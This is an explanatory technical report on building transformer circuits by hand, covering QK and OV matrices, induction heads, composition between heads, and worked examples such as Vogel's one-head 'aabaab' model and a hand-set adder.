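# Transformer circuits built by hand and the induction head

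## What a transformer computes and what it means to set its weights by hand

A transformer is a type of neural network that reads a sequence of text units and predicts which unit comes next. GPT-3 and most language models since are transformers. A transformer's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers in its matrices. Normally, a training program finds these numbers by adjusting them little by little to improve the network's predictions on a large body of text. But a person can also pick a task, decide how the network should solve it, and set the weights by hand. vgel.me's *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*, a programmer's account of a tiny model patterned on GPT-2, describes doing this in one evening, without training or weights from another model.

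The induction head is the standard example of a hand-built circuit (a circuit is a few parts of a network that together produce one behaviour). It continues a repeated pattern by finding the earlier occurrence of the current unit of text and copying whatever followed it. Building one by hand requires a fairly exact description of what a transformer computes. Researchers who study the insides of these networks still use the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, starts from it.

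### From tokens to a prediction

The models in this report are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character, and all tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position for that token and 0s everywhere else. If the vocabulary is just A, B and C, then A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1).

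The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns this one-hot vector into a vector of length $d_{model}$, the width of the network. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so $W_E$ works as a table with a column for each token. A second table, $W_P$, has a column for each position in the text. In the simplest scheme, the network adds the token's column and the position's column, so an A in first place and an A in fifth place start with different vectors.

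That sum is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result to it. Information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at each position into logits, one raw number for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts them into probabilities. The output at position $i$ is a prediction of the token at position $i+1$.

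With no layers, a transformer reduces to the product $W_U W_E$, a table with one number for each pair of current and next token. At best, it can reflect how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack", an example from Elhage and colleagues. Predictions that depend on earlier text require moving information between positions, and only the attention heads in a transformer do that.

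### One head, two matrices

An attention head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from the residual stream at the position that receives information, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position that might supply it. These vectors have length $d_{head}$, which is less than the width of the residual stream. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, times a factor β. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The head averages the values with those weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the width of the residual stream.

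Substituting each step into the next leaves two formulas:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\beta\, x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$$

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

So the four matrices affect the head's output only through two products. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies and which dimensions of the receiving vector it writes to. A designer can choose the two separately. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In a model made only of attention heads, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

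| Matrix | Shape (rows × columns) | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $W_E$ | $d_{model} \times n_{vocab}$ | token to vector |
| $W_P$ | $d_{model} \times n_{context}$ | position to vector |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | $d_{head} \times d_{model}$ | vector to query, key, value |
| $W_O$ | $d_{model} \times d_{head}$ | averaged value back to full width |
| $W_{QK}$, $W_{OV}$ | $d_{model} \times d_{model}$ | where to attend; what to copy where |
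| $W_U$ | $n_{vocab} \times d_{model}$ | vector to logits |

(These shapes assume that vectors are columns. Program code often stores them as rows, as vgel.me's does, and there the same matrices appear transposed.)

The models that Elhage and colleagues trained typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer, for a width of 768. A QK matrix in such a model has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64, because the queries and keys have only 64 dimensions. Running a large model with the multiplied-out products would be very wasteful, but they are more convenient for design. In a tiny model, $d_{head}$ can be as large as the width, which removes the limit on rank.

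The softmax step surprises people who set weights by hand, because a head that matches one token can still mix in the others. Suppose the text is A B C, and the head at C has a raw match of 1 with the position of A and 0 with the other two. With β = 1, the exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If the OV matrix copies tokens unchanged, the head writes a blend that is only 58% A into the stream at C. With β = 10, the first exponential is about 22,026 and the weights are 0.9999, 0.00005 and 0.00005, so the head in effect copies A. vgel.me gives the same figures for scores of (1, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0), and notes that (2, 1, 1) gives the same result as (1, 0, 0) because only the differences between scores matter.

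Trained models normally set β to $1/\sqrt{d_{head}}$ and leave any further scaling to the learned weights. In a hand-built model, the designer chooses β, and the right value depends on the length of the text. With one matching position among $n$, the match gets a share of $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + n - 1)$ of the attention. At β = 10, that share falls from 99.99% with three positions to about 96% with a thousand.

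The causal mask adds minus infinity (in code, a huge negative number) to the score of every later position, which makes the exponential of that score zero. During training, this prevents the network from using the token it should predict. A hand-built model isn't trained, so it doesn't need the mask for this purpose, but most builders keep it because it is part of the architecture they want to explain.

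A layer usually has several heads. They run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream.

### The copying task

Most of the circuits that follow have the task of predicting B after the second A in a text that contains A B … A, where A and B can be any tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where the rule gives "sat on the mat", one token at a time.

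The copying rule has to work for any pair of tokens, including one that appears for the first time in the text at hand. A table of common word pairs would get "Barack Obama" right but fail on a pair it didn't contain. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for the rule on repeated sequences of random tokens. They count a head as an induction head if, on such a sequence, it attends to the tokens that came right after earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logit of whatever token it attends to (copying).

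The rule as stated doesn't specify what to do when A has occurred twice with different successors. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024), a mathematical study of these heads, describes the head as detecting every earlier occurrence. If all the occurrences get the same score, softmax splits the attention equally, so two different successors get half each.

A single head on the starting vectors can't do this in general. At the second A, a query for "A" matches the first A, but copying from there yields A again. The head needs to attend to B, one position later, but the starting vector there contains only the token B and its position, so it doesn't record that A came before. A head in an earlier layer can write "the previous token was A" into the stream at B, where a head in a later layer can use it.

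This is composition: a later head reads what an earlier head wrote. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes three channels for it.

- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries and so changes what the later head searches for.
- In K-composition, the output enters the later head's keys and changes which positions match a search.
- In V-composition, the output enters the later head's values and changes what the later head copies once it has attended somewhere.

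The remedy described above, with a note left at B for a later head to match, is K-composition. In symbols, if the earlier head (1) copied from position $k$ to position $j$, the later head's (2) score for position $j$ gains a term

$$\beta\, A^{(1)}_{jk}\; x_i^T\, W^{(2)}_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV}\, x_k .$$

If the product $W^{(2)}_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV}$ is zero, the later head's keys don't depend on the earlier head. To connect the two heads, a designer has to make the right entries of this product non-zero.

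V-composition only moves information twice, so two heads linked this way behave like a single "virtual" head with attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and OV matrix $W^{(2)}_{OV}W^{(1)}_{OV}$. For example, two heads in successive layers that each attend one position back carry a token two positions forward. Elhage and colleagues stress that Q- and K-composition do not reduce like this, because they change the attention pattern itself. The post *formalizing composition* on the forum LessWrong notes that without any composition, the layers would be equivalent to one layer holding all the heads, so two layers of 12 heads would be equivalent to one layer of 24.

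### What the simplified model leaves out

People who build circuits by hand usually work with a simplified transformer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists layer normalisation and the nonlinear MLP among the parts of a real block that a schematic version omits. It still defends the schematic version because that version keeps the main structural fact, which is that many components add their contributions to one common stream.

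**Leaving out the MLP** is by far the largest cut. The MLP is the feed-forward sub-layer that follows attention, and it applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position independently of the other positions. Elhage and colleagues count two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters in its MLPs. They left MLPs out partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness of their work. Without MLPs, every number in the residual stream can be traced back to particular tokens through a chain of matrix products and attention weights. This is because the stream is then strictly a linear combination of the embeddings and the head outputs, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) states in its formal setup.

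**No layer normalisation.** Before a layer reads the stream, a real model subtracts the mean of the vector, divides by its spread and applies a learned scale and shift. Every step except the division is fixed and can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division makes building by hand harder because it rescales the queries and keys at each position by an amount that depends on the vector there, so β no longer has a single value across the text. The problem is mild at the start of a one-hot model, where every position has the same number of ones and hence the same mean and spread. It gets worse once heads have written different amounts to different positions.

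The transformer has **no biases**, which are constants that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. In principle, leaving them out doesn't limit what it can compute, because if one dimension of the stream is reserved to always equal 1, an ordinary weight on that dimension can add the same constant.

With **one-hot embeddings**, two different tokens have a dot product of exactly 0 and a token with itself exactly 1, so an identity matrix in the token dimensions of $W_{QK}$ tests for "same token" without error. But the width must be at least as large as the vocabulary, and the embeddings don't capture similarity, so "cat" is as far from "cats" as from "Tuesday". Trained models don't have one-hot embeddings. The vocabulary in Elhage and colleagues' work had about 50,000 tokens, against a typical width of 768, so the token vectors had to overlap, and a head that matches one token will also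 respond a little to others.

The bias rule changes only how the model is written down. The other three change the conditions the model has to work under, so a circuit that works without them may need extra parts, or may fail, when they are added back.

### Why people write weights by hand

One reason to set weights by hand is to check one's own understanding. In 2021 the AI company Anthropic published exercises on its Transformer Circuits Thread that ask the reader to write individual weights for attention heads so that the heads carry out given algorithms. The stated purpose is to make sure one understands the mechanism "all the way down to individual parameters" without glossing over any confusion. Filling in the matrices for a head that "finds the previous A and copies what came next" requires specifying details this description leaves out, such as which dimensions hold the previous token,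 which head put it there, and by how much the right score beats the wrong ones. The person who built the vgel.me model had a more basic version of the same motive, because they had read a popular explanation of transformers and still didn't see what distinguished a query from a key.

Mathematicians also write down weights to prove that an architecture can perform a task, since a single working set is proof enough. *How Transformers Get Rich* proves this way that two layers with one head each, and no MLPs, are enough for the basic induction head. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives explicit weights for a three-layer transformer that does the same without positional encoding, and whose first layer works out the positions. Neither construction implies that training would produce those weights.

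The remaining use of models with hand-set weights is to test methods for reading circuits out of weights before applying them to trained networks. Nobody knows a trained network's mechanism in advance, so a researcher who claims to have found it has no known answer to check against. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes models compiled from programs as having a mechanism "known by construction", and *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) makes a similar point about networks whose weights an AI agent wrote, since the agent describes each feature before setting the weights for it. If a method gets the mechanism of such a model wrong, researchers can see the error.

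## Predicting the next letter with one attention head

Text that only repeats "abab…" needs no attention. The next letter depends on the current one alone, so a table of which token follows which is enough, and a transformer with no layers is such a table. Give a and b the one-hot vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), let $W_E$ be the identity, and let $W_U$ swap the two entries and multiply them by 10:

$$W_U W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 10 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

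Each column represents a current token and each row a possible next token. After an a, the logits are 0 for a and 10 for b, which softmax turns into a probability of 99.995% for b.

Elhage and colleagues call such a table a bigram model and warn against treating its unembedding as the inverse of its embedding. If $W_U$ were the inverse of $W_E$ here, their product would be the identity matrix, and the model would predict that every letter repeats.

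The table can't predict the text "aabaab…" perfectly. The letter after b is always a, but the letter after a is equally often a or b. Whichever letter the table predicts after a, it gets one letter in three wrong.

### Vogel's eight-dimensional model

Theia Vogel's hand-made model, published on vgel.me in September 2023, continues "aabaab…" with a single attention head. Vogel had started with "abab…" but dropped it as too easy. In the new text, the last two letters determine the next one: b follows aa, a follows ab or ba, and bb never occurs.

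The model reads up to five tokens. Two would be enough, but with five the head also has to ignore irrelevant letters. Each residual-stream vector has eight dimensions: five hold a one-hot position, two hold a one-hot token, and one starts empty as scratch space. The model has no MLP or layer normalisation.

The keys copy the position dimensions. The query at each position holds 1024 in the dimension for that position and in the dimension for the one before it. In the position dimensions, the QK matrix is therefore

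$$W_{QK} = 1024 \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0 \\ 1&1&0&0&0 \\ 0&1&1&0&0 \\ 0&0&1&1&0 \\ 0&0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a row for each receiving position and a column for each position it might read. Even after the usual division by $\sqrt{8}$, the two chosen positions lead the others by about 362, so softmax gives each of them 0.5 and the rest practically nothing. The first position has only itself to attend to. In an earlier version of the post, Vogel had the queries and keys the other way round, which is fine because only their product matters. Training can produce something similar: Elhage and colleagues show a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the present token or the previous one.

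The value matrix writes 1 into the scratch dimension for an a and −1 for a b. The head averages the two values it attends to, so the average $s$ is 1 for aa and 0 for ab or ba. The output matrix and its bias then add $1024(1-s)$ to the a dimension and $1024s$ to the b dimension. The model reuses its token embeddings as the unembedding, so it reads the logits directly from the two token dimensions.

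| Last two letters | Average $s$ | Head adds to (a, b) | Current token adds to (a, b) | Logits (a, b) | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aa | 1 | (0, 1024) | (1, 0) | (1, 1024) | b |
| ab | 0 | (1024, 0) | (0, 1) | (1024, 1) | a |
| ba | 0 | (1024, 0) | (1, 0) | (1025, 0) | a |
| bb | −1 | (2048, −1024) | (0, 1) | (2048, −1023) | a |

### Why the output needs a large factor

The fourth column of the table shows the reason for the 1024 in the output. The head adds its output to the stream, so the one-hot vector of the current token is still in the token dimensions when the unembedding reads them. This vector adds 1 to the logit of the current letter, which biases the model towards repeating it, as the identity table did in the zero-layer model.

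With a factor of 1 in place of 1024, the logits would be (1, 1) after both aa and ab. They would differ only after ba, where they would be (2, 0). Vogel's code picks the first of two equal logits, which is the one for a, so after aa it would print a's forever.

Any factor above 1 breaks the ties correctly. A factor of 2 gives b a probability of 73% after aa, which is enough if the program always picks the more likely letter. With a factor of 1024, the probability is so close to 1 that random sampling gives the same text. Separate output dimensions would also avoid the conflict, but then the unembedding could no longer be a copy of the embedding.

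Vogel tested the model on "aab" repeated ten times, and it got all 27 predictions right. Because the model receives only the last five letters, these tests contain just six different inputs, so they are weaker evidence than tests on 27 different inputs would be. But the attention pattern makes the prediction depend only on the last two letters, so the four rows of the table cover every input of two or more letters. (Given a single "a", the model predicts "b", which is acceptable because either letter could follow.) The "bb" row also explains why the model recovers from "bbbbb", an input outside its task, and continues with "aabaab…".

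The model computes this pattern very inefficiently. Vogel estimates that it uses about 4,000 floating-point operations per letter, compared with eight instructions in hand-written assembly code.

### Skip-trigrams and what a single head can't copy

In Vogel's model an a in the window always pushes towards b, and a b always pushes towards a, whatever the other letter is. The averaging works because this task needs nothing more than adding up the two pushes. Elhage and colleagues describe the same restriction for one-layer attention-only models in general. Leaving position aside, each head comes down to two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

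$$W_E^T W_{QK} W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

The QK table gives the score between a current token and an earlier source token. The OV table gives the change in every next-token logit when the head attends to that source. Together they describe skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C", where A is the source, B the current token and C the token the head makes more likely. In the models Elhage and colleagues trained, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

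Neither table has an entry for B and C together. The head's effect is roughly a product $f_1(A,B)\,f_2(A,C)$, and this has an odd consequence in the example that Elhage and colleagues give. Suppose one head is to help with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Say that "in" and "at" each put 0.8 of their attention on "keep", and that the OV table gives "keep" an effect of +5 on "mind" and +5 on "bay". The head then adds:

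| Text so far | Logit of "mind" | Logit of "bay" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| keep … in | +4 | +4 |
| keep … at | +4 | +4 |

A head that raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A designer could change the 0.8 for either preposition, but this would scale both entries in that preposition's row equally. Two heads, one for each phrase, could keep them separate. The direct path from embedding to unembedding could also favour "mind" after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors in trained heads and think the trade-off is probably worthwhile for the model as a whole.

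(The attention weight itself isn't quite a function of two tokens, because softmax makes each source compete with everything else in the text. Once that weight is fixed, though, the effect on the output depends on the source alone.)

Trained one-layer models do copy. In one that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of 12 heads appeared to copy, judging by the eigenvalues of their OV tables. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. They consider positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a table with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits. The QK table limits what these heads copy by sending attention only to tokens that could plausibly come next. For example, a tokenizer may keep "Ralph" whole after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At "R", some heads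 attend back to an earlier whole "Ralph" and predict "alph". This depends on a stored association between "R" and "Ralph", even though it looks like continuing a repeated pattern.

For arbitrary pairs there is no such association to use. Compare two texts:

- A B C D A, where the copying rule gives B
- C B A D A, where it gives D

In both texts, B is in second place, D in fourth and the current A in fifth. A first-layer head computes each score from the two tokens and their positions, so the scores for B and D are the same in both texts. If the head attends more to B than to D in one text, it does so in the other as well, and no choice of weights changes that. The texts differ only in the tokens before B and D, which the starting vectors there don't record. (This argument is about a single head. How large a one-layer model would have to be to get round the problem is a matter for formal proof.)

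### An adder that leaves the carrying to Python

The code around Vogel's weights only turns letters into numbers, cuts the text to five tokens, picks the likelier next letter and appends it. The same code would run any other set of weights with the same dimensions, so the ability to continue "aabaab…" comes from the weights.

ForgeFormer is less clear-cut. *pen is mightier than the gpu* (2026), a blog post by a student of interpretability, presents it as a two-layer transformer that adds two two-digit numbers. For 17 + 25, its input is the digits 1, 7, 2, 5 and an end marker that collects the results. Each vector has three dimensions. One is left empty for the sum of the units, one holds the digit, and one holds the position, which is +1 at odd places and −1 at even places. The units digits therefore have −1, and the tens digits and the end marker have +1.

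In the first layer, the end marker's score is +100 with the units digits and −100 with everything else, so the end marker attends equally to 7 and 5. Their average is 6, which the value matrix doubles to 12. The second layer reverses the sign of the keys, so the end marker attends equally to 1, 2 and itself. Its own digit is 0, so the average is 1, which the value matrix triples to 3. The end marker's vector is now (12, 3, 1).

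The network stops here, and ordinary Python checks whether 12 is at least 10, carries the 1, and computes (3 + 1) × 10 + 2 = 42. The author calls this readout a hack and explains that the aim was to see attention layers handle the units and the tens separately. The network does demonstrate that, but calling it "a transformer that adds" is too generous, because the weights only select digits by place and sum them. Python handles the carry, which is the one step here that isn't a plain sum.

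Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. One of its rules is "The model does the work, not the code." The inference code must contain no carry logic and must be generic enough to run a different task with different weights. ForgeFormer would fail this test, and Vogel's model would pass. The contest lists hand-coded and trained entries separately. The smallest hand-coded entry has 10 parameters, and the smallest trained one has 62.

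*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a 36-parameter entry that does handle the carry. The model tracks how much of the total it still has to write and at each step picks the largest digit that fits, so carrying needs no separate step. As in ForgeFormer, attention produces averages but the task requires sums. ForgeFormer solves this by multiplying by 2 and 3, but fixed multipliers work only when the number of attended tokens is fixed. In the 36-parameter model that number grows with the text, so a head computes a factor that shrinks at the same rate, and the model scales the candidate digits by this factor before comparing them with the average. The author says they can hand-code this model but not one that writes poetry, and doubts that training could find these weights, partly because the logits are so large.

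### Hard-coding English grammar

In 2021 the LessWrong contributor MadHatter announced in *Teaser* that they had spent about a year and a half of spare time setting weights by hand for language tasks. They reported translating about 150 sentences from English into French, telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a set of a couple of hundred, and doing some sentiment analysis. They hoped that understanding a language model in this much detail would make it easier to predict how an AI system might misread ambiguous instructions.

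The follow-up, *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, explains the method. MadHatter gives each dimension a linguistic name such as "noun", "singular" or "adjective", and writes matrices as lists of rules from one name to another. A worked example tries to separate "She saw a red apple" from "She saw a red". One head lets adjectives search for nouns. At "red" it finds "apple" and copies back a mark, "licensed", which tells later layers that the adjective has something to modify. Most other words attend to markers at the start and end of the sentence, and these have a value of zero. (The head reads a later word, so it needs a transformer without a causal mask.)

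For the sentence without "apple", the post gives the output at "red" as zero, but the scores it lists don't produce that. With no noun to match, "red" has a score of 0 with all six tokens, so softmax gives each of them one sixth of the attention. Two of the six, "saw" and "red" itself, have the value "licensed", so the output at "red" is one third of "licensed" instead of zero. Increasing β doesn't help because the scores are equal. A weak match between adjectives and the two markers would fix this, because the head could then attend to the markers, which don't carry the value "licensed", when there is no noun. The positional terms that the example leaves out might also fix it, since they direct an adjective's attention to the next position, which here holds the end marker.

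MadHatter ultimately wanted to compete with a trained transformer of similar size on a modern dataset, which they guessed might take several person-years. The project fell far short of this goal. The post stops before explaining the full grammar network and refers readers to 1,800 lines of poorly commented code. It also gives no accuracy on unseen sentences, though MadHatter noted that a programmer who fixes rules after seeing them fail will do disproportionately well on the sentences already examined.

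A commenter on the post objected that language researchers had tried hand-written rules for decades and mostly concluded that some learning from data is necessary. Moving the rules into a transformer's weights doesn't obviously change this. MadHatter replied with several untested ways to combine hand-written rules with learning, such as starting training from hand-set weights plus noise, or replacing parts of a trained model with hand-written rules one at a time.

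Under *Teaser*, another commenter described setting a network's weights by hand to solve a gridworld, a simple navigation task. The weights gave the best action everywhere, but training later produced a very different algorithm. This was partly because the hand-set weights gave different actions almost equal values, which was enough to choose correctly, but larger gaps lowered the training loss. Vogel's model also chooses the same letters with a factor of 2 as with a factor of 1024, but a training loss would differ between the two.

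## Dividing the residual stream by role

For the copying task, a first-layer head has to record at B's position that the previous token was A. It adds this information to a vector that already holds B, so the designer has to choose which dimensions receive it.

### Why the previous token needs its own block

Take the three-token vocabulary again, with A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0), and suppose the head adds the previous token to the same three dimensions that hold the current one:

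- B after A: (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 0)
- A after B: (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0)

The results are the same, so no later layer can tell from these dimensions which token came first.

Adding twice the previous token would make the vectors differ, giving (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), but a later head still couldn't read the previous token separately. A head reads a linear function of the stream, so with current token $c$ and previous token $p$ it gets $w_c + 2w_p$ for some weights $w$. This is independent of the current token only if all the entries of $w$ are equal, and then it doesn't depend on the previous token either. For example, a search for "previous token A" would score 2 at B after A but 3 at A after A, so softmax would favour the wrong position.

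The usual solution is to give each role its own block of dimensions. If the first three dimensions hold the current token and the next three hold the previous token, B after A is (0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0) and A after B is (1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0).

*Implementing an SHA transformer by hand*, a blog post on building a hash function into a transformer, calls these blocks registers. Its first example takes the input "cafebeef". Six dimensions form the input register, which holds a one-hot letter from a to f. Two more hold the position, and another six form an empty register named "shifted". One attention layer copies the following letter into "shifted", and a mask in the code sets the layer's output to zero in all other dimensions. The layer can use the following letter because this model has no working causal mask. Afterwards, the first position has c in its input register and a in "shifted". Across all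 positions, "shifted" holds "afebeeff", and the input register still holds "cafebeef". The layer copies the last f from its own position because no letter follows it.

### Reading, writing and clearing

Suppose the stream consists of a current-token block followed by a previous-token block. The matrices of a previous-token head are then

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

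where $I$ is the identity matrix. The non-zero columns of $W_{OV}$ are the dimensions the head reads at the position it attends to, and the non-zero rows are the dimensions it writes at the receiving position.

A later head can use the record only if one of its input matrices has non-zero columns in the previous-token block. With $W_K^{(2)} = (0 \;\; I)$, the product $W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)}$ is the identity, and the later head's keys contain the whole record. If $W_K^{(2)} = (I \;\; 0)$ instead, the product is zero and the record doesn't affect the keys. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights because they act as a direct connection between two layers, even when other layers lie between them.

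In a trained model these products are rarely exactly zero, so Elhage and colleagues measure their size. For V-composition, they compute

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{(2)} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. K-composition uses $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ in place of $W_{OV}^{(2)}$, and Q-composition uses its transpose. By default they subtract the value that random matrices of the same shapes would give.

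To clear a block, a layer has to write the negative of the block's content. A head can do this by attending to its own position with an OV matrix of $-I$ in that block. But softmax never gives one position all the attention when others are available. If the head puts 99% of its attention on its own position, 1% of the old content remains, and the head also subtracts a little of what other positions hold.

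An MLP works on each position separately, so it can clear a block exactly. For a single number $x$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -x, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x),$$

so two hidden units are enough to erase one dimension. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of techniques for writing algorithms into transformer weights, list a general version called "Cancel Residual". To make a layer replace $x$ by $f(x)$, the designer builds $f'(x) = f(x) - x$, and the stream's own addition does the rest.

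Elhage and colleagues saw hints that trained models clear information from the residual stream. Some MLP neurons had output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads attended mostly to the present token and had large negative eigenvalues in their OV matrix. They note that these neurons and heads might instead delete information only under certain conditions.

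### Two heads that look two tokens back

The first Transformer Circuits Thread exercise is a good test of reading and writing blocks of dimensions. The stream has 16 dimensions and each head has 4. Head 1 is in the first layer and head 2 is in the second, and both attend to the previous token. Head 1 has to copy dimensions 0–3 to 8–11. Head 2 has to copy three dimensions that head 1 does not change and one that head 1 has written.

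There are many correct answers. In the one below, head 2 reads dimensions 4, 5, 6 and 8 and writes them to 12–15. Each symbol represents a 4 × 4 matrix:

$$W_V^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ I \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & P & Q & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ I \end{pmatrix}$$

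$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0 \\ 0&1&0&0 \\ 0&0&1&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying out gives

$$W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ I&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{OV}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&P&Q&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ Q&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

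If both heads put all their attention one position back, the stream at position $i$ after the second layer is

$$x_i + \left(W_{OV}^{(1)} + W_{OV}^{(2)}\right) x_{i-1} + W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_{i-2}$$

The last term is the look two tokens back. Its matrix contains a single 1, which connects dimension 0 to dimension 15. If dimensions 8–15 start out empty, position $i$ ends up with the following content:

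| Dimensions at position $i$ | Content | Source position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–7 | starting content | $i$ |
| 8–11 | dimensions 0–3 | $i-1$ |
| 12–14 | dimensions 4–6 | $i-1$ |
| 15 | dimension 0 | $i-2$ |

According to the exercise, the two heads use 7/8 of their capacity to look one token back and 1/8 to look two back. This is right only if dimension 8 starts out empty. The matrix for the one-token term contains eight 1s, and the eighth copies the starting content of dimension 8 from the previous position to dimension 15. If dimension 8 isn't empty at the start, dimension 15 receives the sum of two unrelated numbers, which is the same problem as putting two tokens in one block.

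The composition measure for this pair is 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25. The chance level for a stream of width $d$ is $1/\sqrt{d}$, so two heads that read and wrote random four-dimensional subspaces of a 16-dimensional stream would also score about 0.25. The score therefore can't distinguish this deliberate link from an accidental one. This is less of a problem at a width of 768, where the chance level is only 0.036. The singular values of $W_V^{(2)} W_O^{(1)}$, which give the strength of each independent channel between the heads, are more informative. For this pair they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, whereas random subspaces would typically give several weaker channels.

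The order of the matrices matters too. Head 1 reads nothing that head 2 writes, so the product in the other order is zero. Elhage and colleagues corrected a published diagram because their code had reordered the factors in a way that is valid for eigenvalues but not for this norm. The corrected version showed more composition than the original.

They often found trained heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and suggested that pairs of heads like this one might do so instead. Using a whole head to carry one small fact, such as whether a text is in the first or third person, is wasteful, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. But the evidence from their own two-layer model was weak, because its loss changed very little when they froze the attention patterns and removed all paths through two heads.

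### Blocks that don't follow the axes

In all these examples, a block is a run of neighbouring dimensions. This makes the matrices easy to read, but a transformer without layer normalisation doesn't need it. Take any rotation matrix $R$ of the same width as the stream, so that $R^T R = I$, and change every matrix that touches the stream:

- $W_E$, $W_P$ and $W_O$, which write to the stream, become $R W_E$, $R W_P$ and $R W_O$.
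- $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_U$, which read from it, become $W_Q R^T$, $W_K R^T$, $W_V R^T$ and $W_U R^T$.

Every stream vector $x$ becomes $Rx$, but the keys don't change, because $(W_K R^T)(Rx) = W_K x$. The queries, values and logits don't change either, so the model makes exactly the same predictions.

Suppose a stream has two dimensions, one for each of two roles. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the first role lies along (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (−0.71, 0.71). A vector with 1 in the first role and 0 in the second now has 0.71 in both dimensions. Each dimension now mixes the two roles, but the vector's dot products with the two role directions are still 1 and 0.

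A block is therefore a subspace, and a hand-built model happens to line its subspaces up with the axes. There is no particular reason for a trained model's subspaces to line up this way, so a single dimension of its stream may mean nothing by itself. Researchers looking for blocks in GPT-2 have to compare subspaces. Products like $W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)}$ are useful for this because rotation leaves them unchanged.

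Layer normalisation limits this freedom slightly. It subtracts the mean of each vector, which removes the component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation commutes with the normalisation only if it leaves this direction fixed and the designer has already folded the learned scale and shift into the neighbouring weights.

### Packing more items than there are dimensions

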